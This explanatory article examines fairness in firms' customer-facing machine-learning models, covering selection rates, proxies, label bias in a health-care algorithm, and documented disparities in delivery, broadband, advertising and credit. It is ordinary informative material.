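# Fairness of Customer-Facing Machine-Learning Decisions and the Case for Routine Bias Screening in Large Firms

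## Customer-facing models and the case for routine screening

A customer-facing model is a machine-learning model whose output affects how a firm analyses or serves its customers, what it charges them or what it offers them. Banks, insurers, retailers and telephone companies run many of these models at once. Software derives each model from past records. The model then uses what the firm knows about a customer to produce a number or a category, and the firm acts on the result. Customers differ in age, sex, race, income and health, and their records differ too, so a firm can end up treating one group worse than another without anyone planning it. Fairness researchers study how to measure these differences in treatment, which of them are wrong and what to do about them. A firm with hundreds of projects also has to decide where to look. One proposal is a screen, a short standard check that every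 project goes through to identify those needing closer study.

### Three kinds of decision

A 2020 paper from AT&T's research arm names three areas in which these models affect customers: customer analytics, customer service treatment and product offerings (Dodwell, Flynn et al., *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications*).

Customer analytics means scoring and sorting customers for the firm's own planning. The usual example in telecommunications is the churn score, which estimates how likely a customer is to leave. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (Gaddamwar, 2026) sets out a design for a churn model. The model uses 19 facts about each customer, including how long they have been a customer, their contract type, payment method and sex, and whether they are a senior citizen, and returns a score between 0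 and 1. Customers above 0.70 go into a high-risk tier, those from 0.40 to 0.70 into a medium tier and the rest into a low tier. Staff then see the three facts that most affected each score, and a table matches those facts to an action.

Service treatment is how a firm deals with its existing customers, including how long they wait on the telephone, whether an insurer pays a claim at once or investigates it first, and what a chatbot replies. A call centre that puts its most valuable customers at the head of the queue might use a ranking like the one in *Data-Driven Telecom Marketing Optimization* (Ali, Ahmed and Attia, 2026). The paper sorts customers by spending, length of custom and services taken, then combines that value tier with the risk of leaving. High-value customers who seem about to leave get personal attention and flexible payment plans, while low-value customers get light, cheap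 contact. Only 428 customers, 6.1% of the total, fall in the most favoured group. Both telecom papers use the same public set of 7,043 customer records, so they show what an operator could build but are not evidence of what any operator runs.

Product-offer decisions determine who sees a discount, a price or an advert. Dodwell and colleagues describe a company that wants to give an exclusive discount to likely early adopters of a new service. It surveys a small sample of customers, trains a model on the answers and applies it to everyone else, using bought-in marketing data on demographics, browsing and purchases. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* that firms have long chosen adverts and coupons in this way. Regulators are now looking at firms' use of the same data to help set prices. The US Federal Trade Commission calls this practice surveillance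 pricing, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in August 2026.

The three kinds overlap. A firm can calculate a churn score for analytics and then use it to decide who gets a bill credit, so a firm that checks only its offers may overlook the model that produced them.

### Scores, thresholds and selection rates

The model gives each customer a score, and people at the firm choose the threshold that turns it into a decision, usually with a budget in mind. A score is not always a probability. Gaddamwar trained the churn models on data adjusted so that half the customers had left, when the true share was 26.5%. The scores are therefore too high, although they still put customers in the right order.

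A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or company policy forbids unequal treatment. Deleting it from the data does little to prevent unequal treatment, because a model can still use proxies, which are features or combinations of features that carry information about the attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives the standard example of a lender whose model has no data on race but learns that a borrower's ZIP code predicts repayment. Because American housing is segregated, the lender may reject many of the same people it would have rejected by using race.

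Philosophers disagree about what counts as a "proxy". Under one narrower definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected attribute. This excludes ZIP code, which also tracks wealth and income. The broad definition, which includes any feature that correlates with the protected attribute, is more useful for a firm because it can look for correlations in its own data without first settling why they exist.

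An invented example shows how the measurements work. A telephone company tests a retention discount on 1,400 customers and offers it to everyone whose churn score is above a threshold.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in the trial | 1,000 | 400 | |
| Offered the discount, threshold 0.70 | 260 (26%) | 72 (18%) | 0.69 |
| Offered the discount, threshold 0.40 | 500 (50%) | 180 (45%) | 0.90 |

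The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's, here 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The discount's ratio falls below 0.8 at the higher threshold but not at the lower one, although the model and every customer's score are the same. A check therefore has to examine the decision, including the threshold, and not just the model. It also has to define the favourable decision, since being selected by the model is favourable for a retention discount but unfavourable for a fraud check on insurance claims.

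De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) note in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* that comparing selection rates requires no data on outcomes. A firm can therefore do it on the day a model goes live, but the comparison cannot show whether the right people got the discount. Other measures compare errors across groups. When groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all the common measures at once.

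### When a disparity is unfair

The ratio of 0.69 is a disparity, a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups. Whether it is also unfair is a matter of judgment that can't be settled by a formula, because most of these models are meant to treat people differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Relative notions of fairness*, reserve the word "discrimination" for treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage to others. In their example, we might think a single employer who turned away left-handed applicants was merely being arbitrary, but if left-handed people lost opportunities across the board, handedness would begin to look like a characteristic in need of protection.

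Equal rates do not prove fairness either. If a firm discouraged a random half of some group from applying for a loan, the selection rate among the remaining applicants would not change, but the firm would still be treating the group unfairly. The same offer can also be worth different things to different people. Barocas and colleagues observe that targeted adverts may tell wealthier people about things they can afford while preying on the money worries of poorer people, as with payday loans. A firm could show those adverts to both groups at the same rate and still do one group more harm.

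The simplest complaint about a disparity is that one group gets less of something worth having, such as a discount or a quick answer on the telephone. How much that matters depends on the good and on whether people can get it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the scholars Creel and Hellman that an arbitrary refusal by one lender is not in itself a moral concern, but becomes one when all lenders use the same tool and the applicant cannot borrow anywhere. By that standard, missing a coupon matters little, though being refused a loan may be serious.

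Sometimes the grounds for treating people differently are irrelevant or only loosely relevant. Barocas and colleagues give the example of barring women from firefighting because women are on average less likely to meet the strength requirement, when the fire service could give every applicant a fitness test. A telephone company that assumed its older customers would stay would make the same mistake, because it has better information, such as each customer's contract type. In Gaddamwar's data, about 42.7% of customers on monthly contracts left, compared with 2.8% of those on two-year contracts.

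Unequal error rates are a separate concern. Suppose the older customers in the example leave just as often as the younger ones, but the model misses more of the older customers who are going to leave. Their low selection rate is then a mistake, and people who qualified by the firm's own criteria don't get the discount. Which errors matter depends on how the firm uses the score. Wrongly marking a claim as suspicious burdens an honest customer, whereas wrongly predicting that a contented customer will leave gives that customer a discount.

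The hardest cases are those in which the model is accurate. If past discrimination has left one group poorer, a model that measures income correctly will pass the disadvantage on. The office-supplies retailer Staples adjusted its online prices according to how close a customer lived to a competitor's shop, and lower-income customers, who often lived farther away, paid more. De-Arteaga and colleagues hold that accurate estimates of what people will pay do not make such a disparity acceptable. Hellman takes the more guarded view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, that compounding an earlier injustice is a reason against an action, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

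Firms have real defences. A discount for everybody wastes money on customers who were never going to leave, and Ali and colleagues recommend cheap tactics for low-value customers to control spending. Firms can also appeal to what Barocas and colleagues call the narrow view of equality of opportunity, which requires only that a firm treat customers alike when they are alike for its purposes. The same authors show how little this demands, since the firm picks the purposes. An employer who set out to hire people willing to accept low pay would pass the test. By the same reasoning, so would a retailer that charged each customer the most that customer would pay.

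A firm may also defend its decisions by citing risk. A lender that ignores the chance of default loses money on some borrowers and has to recover it from others. Lenders can often soften the effect on riskier applicants by adjusting the interest rate instead of refusing the loan. The defence has limits even when the risk is real. Barocas and colleagues suggest that we may want insurers to disregard the expected cost of a pre-existing illness that the customer could not help.

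Differences in need can also justify treating customers differently, and sometimes require it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that targeting everyone equally for COVID-19 vaccines favoured people on high incomes, because people on low incomes often faced a higher risk of infection. Similarly, a firm that routes customers with impaired hearing to a text service serves them better by treating them differently.

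Whether a firm can justify treating groups differently depends largely on whether the difference it relies on is real. If a bank's model underestimates women's likelihood of repaying, the bank can't justify the disparity by pointing to risk, and it also loses good business. If the estimate is accurate, treating the groups more equally may cost money, which the firm, its other customers or, where the state steps in, taxpayers must pay. In the telephone company's trial, the 18% is fairly easy to defend if older customers seldom leave, but hard to defend if the model merely fails to spot the ones who do. The ratio is 0.69 in both cases, so a screen can only flag a project, which then needs a full review, a detailed study of where the disparity comes from and whether the firm can justify it.

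### The argument for a shared screen

Dodwell and colleagues argue that firms should organise this work centrally, because a large company has many machine-learning projects and few specialists in law, privacy or compliance. They believe such specialists already knew enough to prevent most of the well-known failures. They object to handling each case separately at deployment, and propose a common process, SIFT, for new projects and models already in use. Each team would record what it tested, found, decided and changed in a bias history, which the next team with a similar project could use as a starting point. Projects that raise no concern would leave the process early. Because decisions made with these models can reach billions of customers, they consider fairness in product offerings, service treatment and analytics essential, and conclude that "significant savings are associated with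 a streamlined process" for detecting bias across projects.

The number of people a mistake could affect is a reason to look for mistakes, but it does not show that one way of looking is cheaper than another. That conclusion depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the other three were true.

1. Customer decisions can be unfair without intent. If unfairness came only from prejudiced employees, a firm would do better to supervise its staff than to test its models.
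2. Scale makes this matter. A modest gap in selection rates affects a great many people when the customer base runs to millions, and a firm with a long list of models cannot give each one a specialist's full attention. Many of those models are already running. In a survey by the software company Algorithmia that Dodwell and colleagues cite, 45% of the companies using machine learning had had models in production for at least a year.
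3. A standard screen finds much of the unfairness. Dodwell and colleagues concede that their check for proxies, which compares features with protected attributes one pair at a time, would miss a proxy made up of several features together. A screen can also fail in the other direction, by flagging so many harmless projects that the full reviews swamp the specialists.
4. Sharing the work across projects lowers its cost. The authors expect the cost per project to be higher at first, while the database holds few similar cases to learn from, and say that long-term adoption will "more likely than not" bring the overall cost down. They give no cost figures from AT&T or anywhere else, and their demonstration follows two imagined marketing projects on partly simulated data.

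## How a customer model comes to treat groups differently

A disparity between groups can enter at any step in building and using a customer model. The team starts with a business goal and picks something measurable to predict. It gathers past customers' records, chooses which facts the model may use and sets a cut-off score. The firm then acts on the scores, records what happens and uses those records to build the next version of the model.

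A company that offers retention discounts to protect its revenue might rank customers by expected loss, the chance of leaving multiplied by monthly spending. If two customers each have a 30% chance of leaving, and one spends $60 a month while the other spends $40, their expected losses are $18 and $12. With a cut-off of $15, only the first gets the discount. A customer who spends $60 qualifies with a 25% chance of leaving, but one who spends $40 needs a 37.5% chance.

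Suppose the company has two groups of 1,000 customers, all with the same 30% chance of leaving. In the first group 600 customers spend $60, in the second 300 do, and everyone else spends $40. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.5. The company used no protected attribute and its churn predictions were exactly right, so the whole gap comes from multiplying those predictions by spending.

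### The target

The target is the outcome a model predicts. Firms seldom have a record of exactly what they care about, so they predict something close to it. Even expected loss is a stand-in for the revenue the discount would save, which depends on whether the customer would leave without the discount and stay if offered it. Gaddamwar cites earlier marketing research which found that retention campaigns depend on identifying these persuadable customers, as well as on accurately predicting who will leave.

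Using a recorded outcome as a stand-in for the real goal does little harm to fairness if the gap between the two is the same for everyone, but the gap often varies. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "label bias" for the errors that arise when the recorded outcome is an imperfect measure of the one that matters.

The clearest case is a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the model's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital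 between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The model used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the next year. Its inputs did not include race. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

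This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically increased from 17.7% to 46.5%.

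They then trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
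| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by only a few percentage points on the usual measures of performance, so a team comparing them might have seen little reason to prefer one. Yet the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles between the lowest model and the highest. Cost was a defensible target, because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost is easy to measure, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used tools judged them by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which makes avoidable costs or illness itself at least as reasonable a target.

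The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a new target combining health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. The study is good evidence of how a target can go wrong, but it describes the product of a decade ago. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) returned to the case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the originals. Because those records reproduce the same hospital's patterns, this second analysis doesn't show whether other hospitals had the problem.

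A telephone company could make a similar mistake if it used the number of helpline calls to identify customers with poor service. Customers who struggle with the language might call less often, so the model would classify them as satisfied.

### The customers in the sample

A model can only find patterns in the records it gets, and some customers are easier to collect records on than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that firms often tune their marketing on part of the customer base, such as one region or postal route, and then apply the result everywhere. The discount for early adopters in the AT&T paper also relies on part of the customer base, since it starts from a survey of a small sample. If few older customers answer, the model has little evidence about which of them like new services, and it may select customers who resemble the young ones who did answer.

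A model trained on a representative sample can still serve a small group badly. Most training methods optimize for overall accuracy, so the largest group counts most. Suppose 90% of customers are under 65, and a simple model predicts correctly for 85% of them and 60% of the older customers. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%. Another version predicts correctly for 84% of the younger customers and 68% of the older ones. Accuracy rises eight points for older customers and falls one point for younger customers, but overall accuracy drops to 82.4%, so a team that judged only by that figure would keep the first version.

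A more flexible model might work well for both groups if there are enough records to train it. But firms often keep models simple to avoid fitting chance patterns, which makes it harder to fit a small group that behaves differently.

### The features

The features are the facts about each customer that go into the model. The table lists all 19 features in Gaddamwar's churn model. They come from records that IBM supplies.

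| Type | Features |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Sex, senior-citizen status, whether the customer has a partner, whether the customer has dependants |
| Services | Telephone, multiple lines, type of internet, online security, online backup, device protection, technical support, streaming television, streaming films |
| Account | Contract type, paperless billing, payment method |
| Billing | Monthly charge, total charges, length of time as a customer |

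An operator would have more data than the public set contains. Gaddamwar's proposed system also uses network quality measurements and support tickets, and the paper mentions call records and competitors' prices as useful data that the public set lacks.

Two of the 19 features, sex and senior-citizen status, are clearly protected attributes, and partner and dependants are close to being protected attributes where the law covers family status. The paper includes all four because they give some indication of how hard it would be for a household to switch provider. It also warns that if the model underestimates churn in a protected group, the operator may "inadvertently discriminate through omission" by sending that group fewer retention offers.

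The other 15 features can also differ between groups. Of the customers who paid by electronic check, 45.3% left, compared with 15.2% of those who paid automatically by credit card. Gaddamwar interprets paying by electronic check as a sign of a looser relationship with the company. It might equally mean that the customer has no credit card. In that case, payment method also carries information about income, which differs by race and age.

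A feature can also mean different things in different groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of asking patients whether they have a red rash, which helps with diagnosis only for some skin colours. Similarly, a drop in use of a company's app may be a good warning that a customer is about to leave, but not for customers who never used the app.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

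A cautious company might respond to that list by deleting sex and senior-citizen status. Neither is among the six features that most influenced Gaddamwar's main model, so deleting them would probably lose little accuracy but might not change many decisions either. Length of time as a customer had the most influence, more than two and a half times that of any other feature.

Together, the remaining features can make up for the missing one, even if each is a weak clue. Suppose a fifth of a company's customers are over 65, and three habits are each three times as common among them as among younger customers: paying by check, keeping a landline and having no streaming service. A customer with one of these habits has a 43% chance of being over 65. If the habits are independent within each age group, a customer with all three has an 87% chance. If older customers had different outcomes in the past,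 the combination of habits will capture much of that difference without the model having to estimate anyone's age.

Deleting the protected attribute also leaves a bad target in place. The health-care model and the researchers' own three models all excluded race, yet the Black share of the top group still ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the target. Putting the attribute back doesn't fix a bad target either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that Black patients are less likely to have been diagnosed with diabetes by a doctor, so a model that predicts diagnosed diabetes can underestimate their risk even if it includes race.

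Removing a customer attribute such as age from a model can create errors. Suppose 40% of younger customers who phone the helpline later leave, compared with only 10% of older callers, who mostly want help with a device. If callers divide evenly by age, a model that can't use age gives every caller a 25% chance of leaving. A company that offers discounts to customers above a 20% cut-off would then waste them on older callers, while a 30% cut-off would miss the younger callers who are about to leave. This example leaves aside whether the law would let the company use age.

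None of this means that removing features is always pointless. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work out when it helps. Let *Y* be the outcome the firm cares about, *Y′* the stand-in on which it trains the model, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* one more that it might add. If the prediction depends on *Z* in a straight-line way, leaving *Z* out reduces the average squared error in predicting *Y* when

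E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)]

have opposite signs, or when the first is zero and *Z* would have changed the predictions. These are the average relationships between *Z* and each outcome among people who are alike on *X*. Past medical bills are the obvious candidate. Of two equally ill patients, the one with larger bills last year will probably have larger bills next year too, but may be no sicker.

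To test the idea, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost from the synthetic hospital records, one with all 150 features and one with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Because the researchers removed race, sex, age and past costs together, the result doesn't show what removing race alone would do. It does suggest that the features worth removing may be ones nobody considers sensitive. A firm usually has no record of *Y*, so it has to judge the first of those two signs from knowledge of the business.

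### The cut-off and the budget

Gaddamwar estimates the effect of contacting only the 20% of customers with the highest churn scores, about 1,408 of 7,043. Roughly 937 of them would actually leave, which is half of all leavers. The other half would not be contacted, and if the model identifies leavers less reliably in one group, that group will be overrepresented among them.

A tight budget also magnifies differences between groups, as the higher threshold did in the telephone company's trial. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, so that the curves still mostly overlap. The disparate impact ratio is 0.76 if the cut-off admits half of the higher-scoring group, 0.63 if it admits a fifth, and 0.49 if it admits 3%.

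Staff who review the scores may reduce the bias or make it worse. In the hospital study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same places at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors corrected a little of the bias, but far less than selection by predicted health would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may also follow a model's advice more readily for some groups than for others, which would create a disparity even if the scores had none.

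### The cost of reaching people

A firm can pick its audience evenly and still reach one group less, because another company's system delivers the message. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, aimed at men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with women seeing it 31% less often than men.

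Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, so a lack of interest among women does not explain why fewer of them saw it. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and the gap between how many men and how many women saw the advert had no clear relationship to a country's record on women's education, employment or legal equality.

Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is price. Advertisers bid for each chance to show an advert, and shops compete hard for women because women do much of the household buying. Facebook suggested bidding about five cents more on average to reach women, and the difference was larger for those aged 25 to 44. An advertiser who offers the same maximum for everyone will therefore lose more of the auctions for women. In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked were also more likely than men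 to put something in their basket, which would make the higher bids sensible for a shop.

The careers site paid almost exactly the same per click for each sex, which seems hard to reconcile with this account. The researchers answer that the site may have lost the more expensive auctions to show ads to women, and those losses would not appear in the prices it paid. They could not see inside Facebook's system and call their explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive".

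They repeated the test in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men saw the advert more often on all three. Women made up only about 14% of the audience on Instagram, but men also clicked more there, so price may not fully explain the gap. The auction also takes into account how likely people are to click. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram: an advert's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the advert's quality. A group can therefore see an advert less often because rivals bid more to reach it or because the system predicts that its members are less likely to respond.

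Lambrecht and Tucker collected their price data in 2016, and the platforms have changed since. More recent evidence supports part of their account. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search in 2024. The agency ran two campaigns that differed only in the instruction to Google's bidding system. When the instruction was to maximize clicks, men accounted for 55.0% of the views by people whose sex Google had estimated. When it was to maximize the number of people using the site's resources, men accounted for 48.6%, and neither sex consistently had more views from week to week.

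In the first campaign, men clicked more often than women, the reverse of the Facebook result, so optimising for clicks would tend to favour men. When the agency ran separate campaigns for each sex with equal budgets, it again paid more per view for women, and men still received 52.2% of the views in the click campaign. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the original gap, but their comparison suggests that an advertiser's choice of goal, which may look like a technical setting, can affect who sees ads for a public service.

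### Feedback into the next model

In Gaddamwar's design, the company records whether each customer accepted the offer, left within 90 days or was still a customer after 180. After the campaign, it uses these records to decide which offers work and, in time, to train a new model to identify persuadable customers.

In the retention example, the company would learn how $60 customers respond to the discount but not how $40 customers would, because they never received it. Those responses provide no basis for training a model to offer the discount to people who spend less, so the original pattern can persist even if the discount would have worked just as well on them. To fix this, the company would need to offer the discount to some customers below the cut-off. A control group that only withholds it from some customers above the cut-off wouldn't be enough.

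De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a stronger version in policing. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and a model trained on those records sends officers back to the same places.

Feedback can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the discount works, and the share of $60 customers who leave falls from 30% to 20%. If the next model's data does not record who had a discount, these customers will look loyal. Their expected loss drops to 0.20 × $60 = $12, below the cut-off, and the company stops making the offer that kept them. A disparity measured at launch may therefore grow, shrink or change direction after retraining, even if nobody alters the design.

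### When the difference is real

Some disparities would remain even if every step went well, because groups may really behave differently. Older customers, for example, may leave less often than younger ones. A firm can look for evidence of a real difference by comparing each group's predictions with what its customers later did. It could take customers who had a predicted 30% chance of leaving and received no offer, since an offer could change the result. If about 30% leave in both age groups, the scores at that level are accurate for both. If 45% of the older customers leave, the model is underestimating their risk of leaving. This check is well suited to churn models, because a closed account is a much more direct record of leaving than a medical bill is of illness.

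Even when a model predicts behaviour correctly, the causes of that behaviour may matter. A customer in an area with only one internet provider will probably stay however bad the service is, so a low churn score is correct. But if the company offers discounts only to customers who are likely to leave, those with the least choice will pay full price.

The check also depends on comparing the right outcome. The health-care model would have passed a comparison of predicted and actual costs, because Black patients did cost less at the same level of illness. But hospitals used cost to decide who needed care. The telephone company's difference between $60 and $40 is also real, and it is relevant if the discount is meant to protect revenue. If the discount were meant to help customers who were struggling to pay, expected loss would be the wrong target, because it favours those who spend more.

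## Disparities documented in prices, service and offers

People outside a firm seldom see its models but can see what it offers different customers, so most public evidence of disparities comes from comparing outcomes and then arguing about the cause. Journalists, regulators and customers have compared outcomes in delivery areas, broadband, credit, insurance claims and groceries. Some compared protected groups, while others mainly compared individual shoppers. Evidence linking the disparities to a machine-learning model is usually weak or missing.

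### Delivery areas

In April 2016 Bloomberg compared access to Amazon's free same-day delivery across neighbourhoods with different racial makeups. All Amazon Prime subscribers paid $99 a year, but only some could use the service. According to MIT Technology Review (2016), Bloomberg found that in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with access. If access is the favourable decision, the disparate impact ratio is about 0.5. In Boston, Amazon served every ZIP code except the three that make up Roxbury. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston* put Roxbury's population at roughly 59% Black and 15% white.

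An Amazon vice president told Bloomberg that demographics played no role. According to GeekWire, the company said it started with ZIP codes where many Prime members lived, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race. WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016) reports that Amazon confirmed a week after the analysis appeared that it would extend the service to Roxbury.

Nobody showed that a machine-learning model drew the delivery map, and the method Amazon described requires only a count of members in each ZIP code. That count can still act as a proxy for race, and the effect may reinforce itself, because people have less reason to join Prime where it offers them less. Bloomberg compared residents, not Prime members, so its ratio does not measure how Amazon treated existing members. Amazon could have estimated that by combining its membership records with census figures.

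### Broadband offers

The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) draws on 1.1 million offers that reporters collected from the websites of AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. The reporters sampled a tenth of the addresses in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, across 45 American cities. They recorded the price and advertised speed of the cheapest plan offered at each address.

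The companies generally charged the same price whatever speed they could supply. AT&T's basic plan cost $55 a month for anything from 0.768 to 300 megabits per second, so some households paid 398 times as much per megabit as others. The reporters classed offers below 25 megabits per second, then the federal minimum for broadband, as "worst deals". They compared how often different kinds of neighbourhood got these offers, including those that a federal agency had graded for mortgage risk in the 1930s, partly by residents' race. The table gives some of the larger gaps.

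| Provider and city | Areas compared | Share offered slow service, first area | Share offered slow service, second area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, Oklahoma City | Lower income / upper income | 53% | 7% |
| AT&T, Oklahoma City | Least white / most white | 51% | 11% |
| AT&T, Kansas City | Graded "hazardous" / graded "best" or "desirable" | 68% | 12% |
| CenturyLink, Las Vegas | Least white / most white | 71% | 40% |
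| Verizon, Washington | Lower income / upper income | 32% | 13% |

In Oklahoma City, 49% of addresses in the least white areas got better than slow service, compared with 89% in the most white areas, a disparate impact ratio of 0.55. The study tested for racial differences between neighbourhoods, not between individuals.

AT&T had told regulators that household density, not income, determined where it built fast lines, and it also cited low demand in some communities. The reporters tested such explanations with a regression that adjusted for population density, the number of competitors and the share of households that already had broadband. They counted a gap of at least five percentage points as a disparity. Adjustment reduced the number of cities with a disparity from 35 to 26 of 38 by income, from 21 to 10 of 32 by race, and from 22 to 13 of the 22 with digitised maps by historical mortgage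 grade. The Markup concluded that the disparities remained in most cases, which is true for income and mortgage grade but not for race.

Even the adjusted figures are hard to interpret. The share of households with broadband accounted for more of the racial gap than any other factor, but people may decline to subscribe because the only service available is slow. In that case, adjusting for it removes part of the disparity it is supposed to explain. On the other hand, the reporters could not include every business factor, and those they included explained only a small part of who got slow service.

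None of the companies disputed that they charged the same for different speeds. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it left out its cheap plan for people on low incomes and a federal subsidy of $30 a month, which together could make the service free. AT&T would not disclose how many customers had either. The industry's trade group, USTelecom, argued that old networks can cost more to run than new ones. CenturyLink's parent company denied considering race and called the method flawed, without identifying a specific fault. EarthLink did not reply, and none of those that replied promised to change the pricing.

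The disparity came from decisions about where to upgrade the network, combined with a flat price. The Markup didn't identify a machine-learning model behind it. The proposal from AT&T's own researchers is limited here, because a process that screens machine-learning projects would not examine a construction plan or a price list. It might still detect the consequences. AT&T let customers pay for a faster plan only if their basic plan already ran at 200 megabits per second or more, so a model that chose customers for upgrade offers would reproduce the neighbourhood gap, even if it accurately predicted who wanted a faster plan.

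### Two credit investigations

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received much better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

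Two couples are too few to show how the bank treated women in general. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis that compared outcomes in the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. The department also read several thousand pages of records and asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department.

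Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. Couples who shared their money often had different credit records because, for example, one spouse's name might be on the mortgage while the other had only a single credit card. The bank could identify the factors behind every decision the regulator asked about.

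The regulator did find faults in customer service and transparency. Customers could not appeal their credit limits for six months, and staff could not tell the entrepreneur how the bank had reached its decision. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints. In 2020 the bank and Apple introduced a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit.

The investigation addressed a narrower question than the one debated in public. A regression that compares applicants with the same credit records does not measure how much worse women's records are overall, or why. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit at higher cost, and called for stronger laws on credit scoring and lending discrimination.

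The second investigation, of the student-loan company Earnest, ended in a settlement in July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, accused the company of failing to guard against unfair outcomes from its AI models. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in more detail how those models worked.

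Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was at first a scorecard, with inputs and weights that staff chose based on what they thought would predict default. One input was the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. The attorney general alleged that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants less likely than white applicants to be approved, or more likely to get worse terms. The allegations do not include the size of the gap. Earnest stopped using the rate in this model in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement.

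Using a school's default rate in lending decisions can do more or less harm depending on how the lender uses it. At Earnest it contributed to a total score, so a good record on other factors might make up for it. In a separate complaint, the Justice Department accused another lender, SouthEast, of racial discrimination in a programme that refinanced loans only for graduates of "eligible" schools. Until April 2021, eligibility depended partly on the school's default rate being below a threshold, so applicants from schools above it could not qualify even with a high income.

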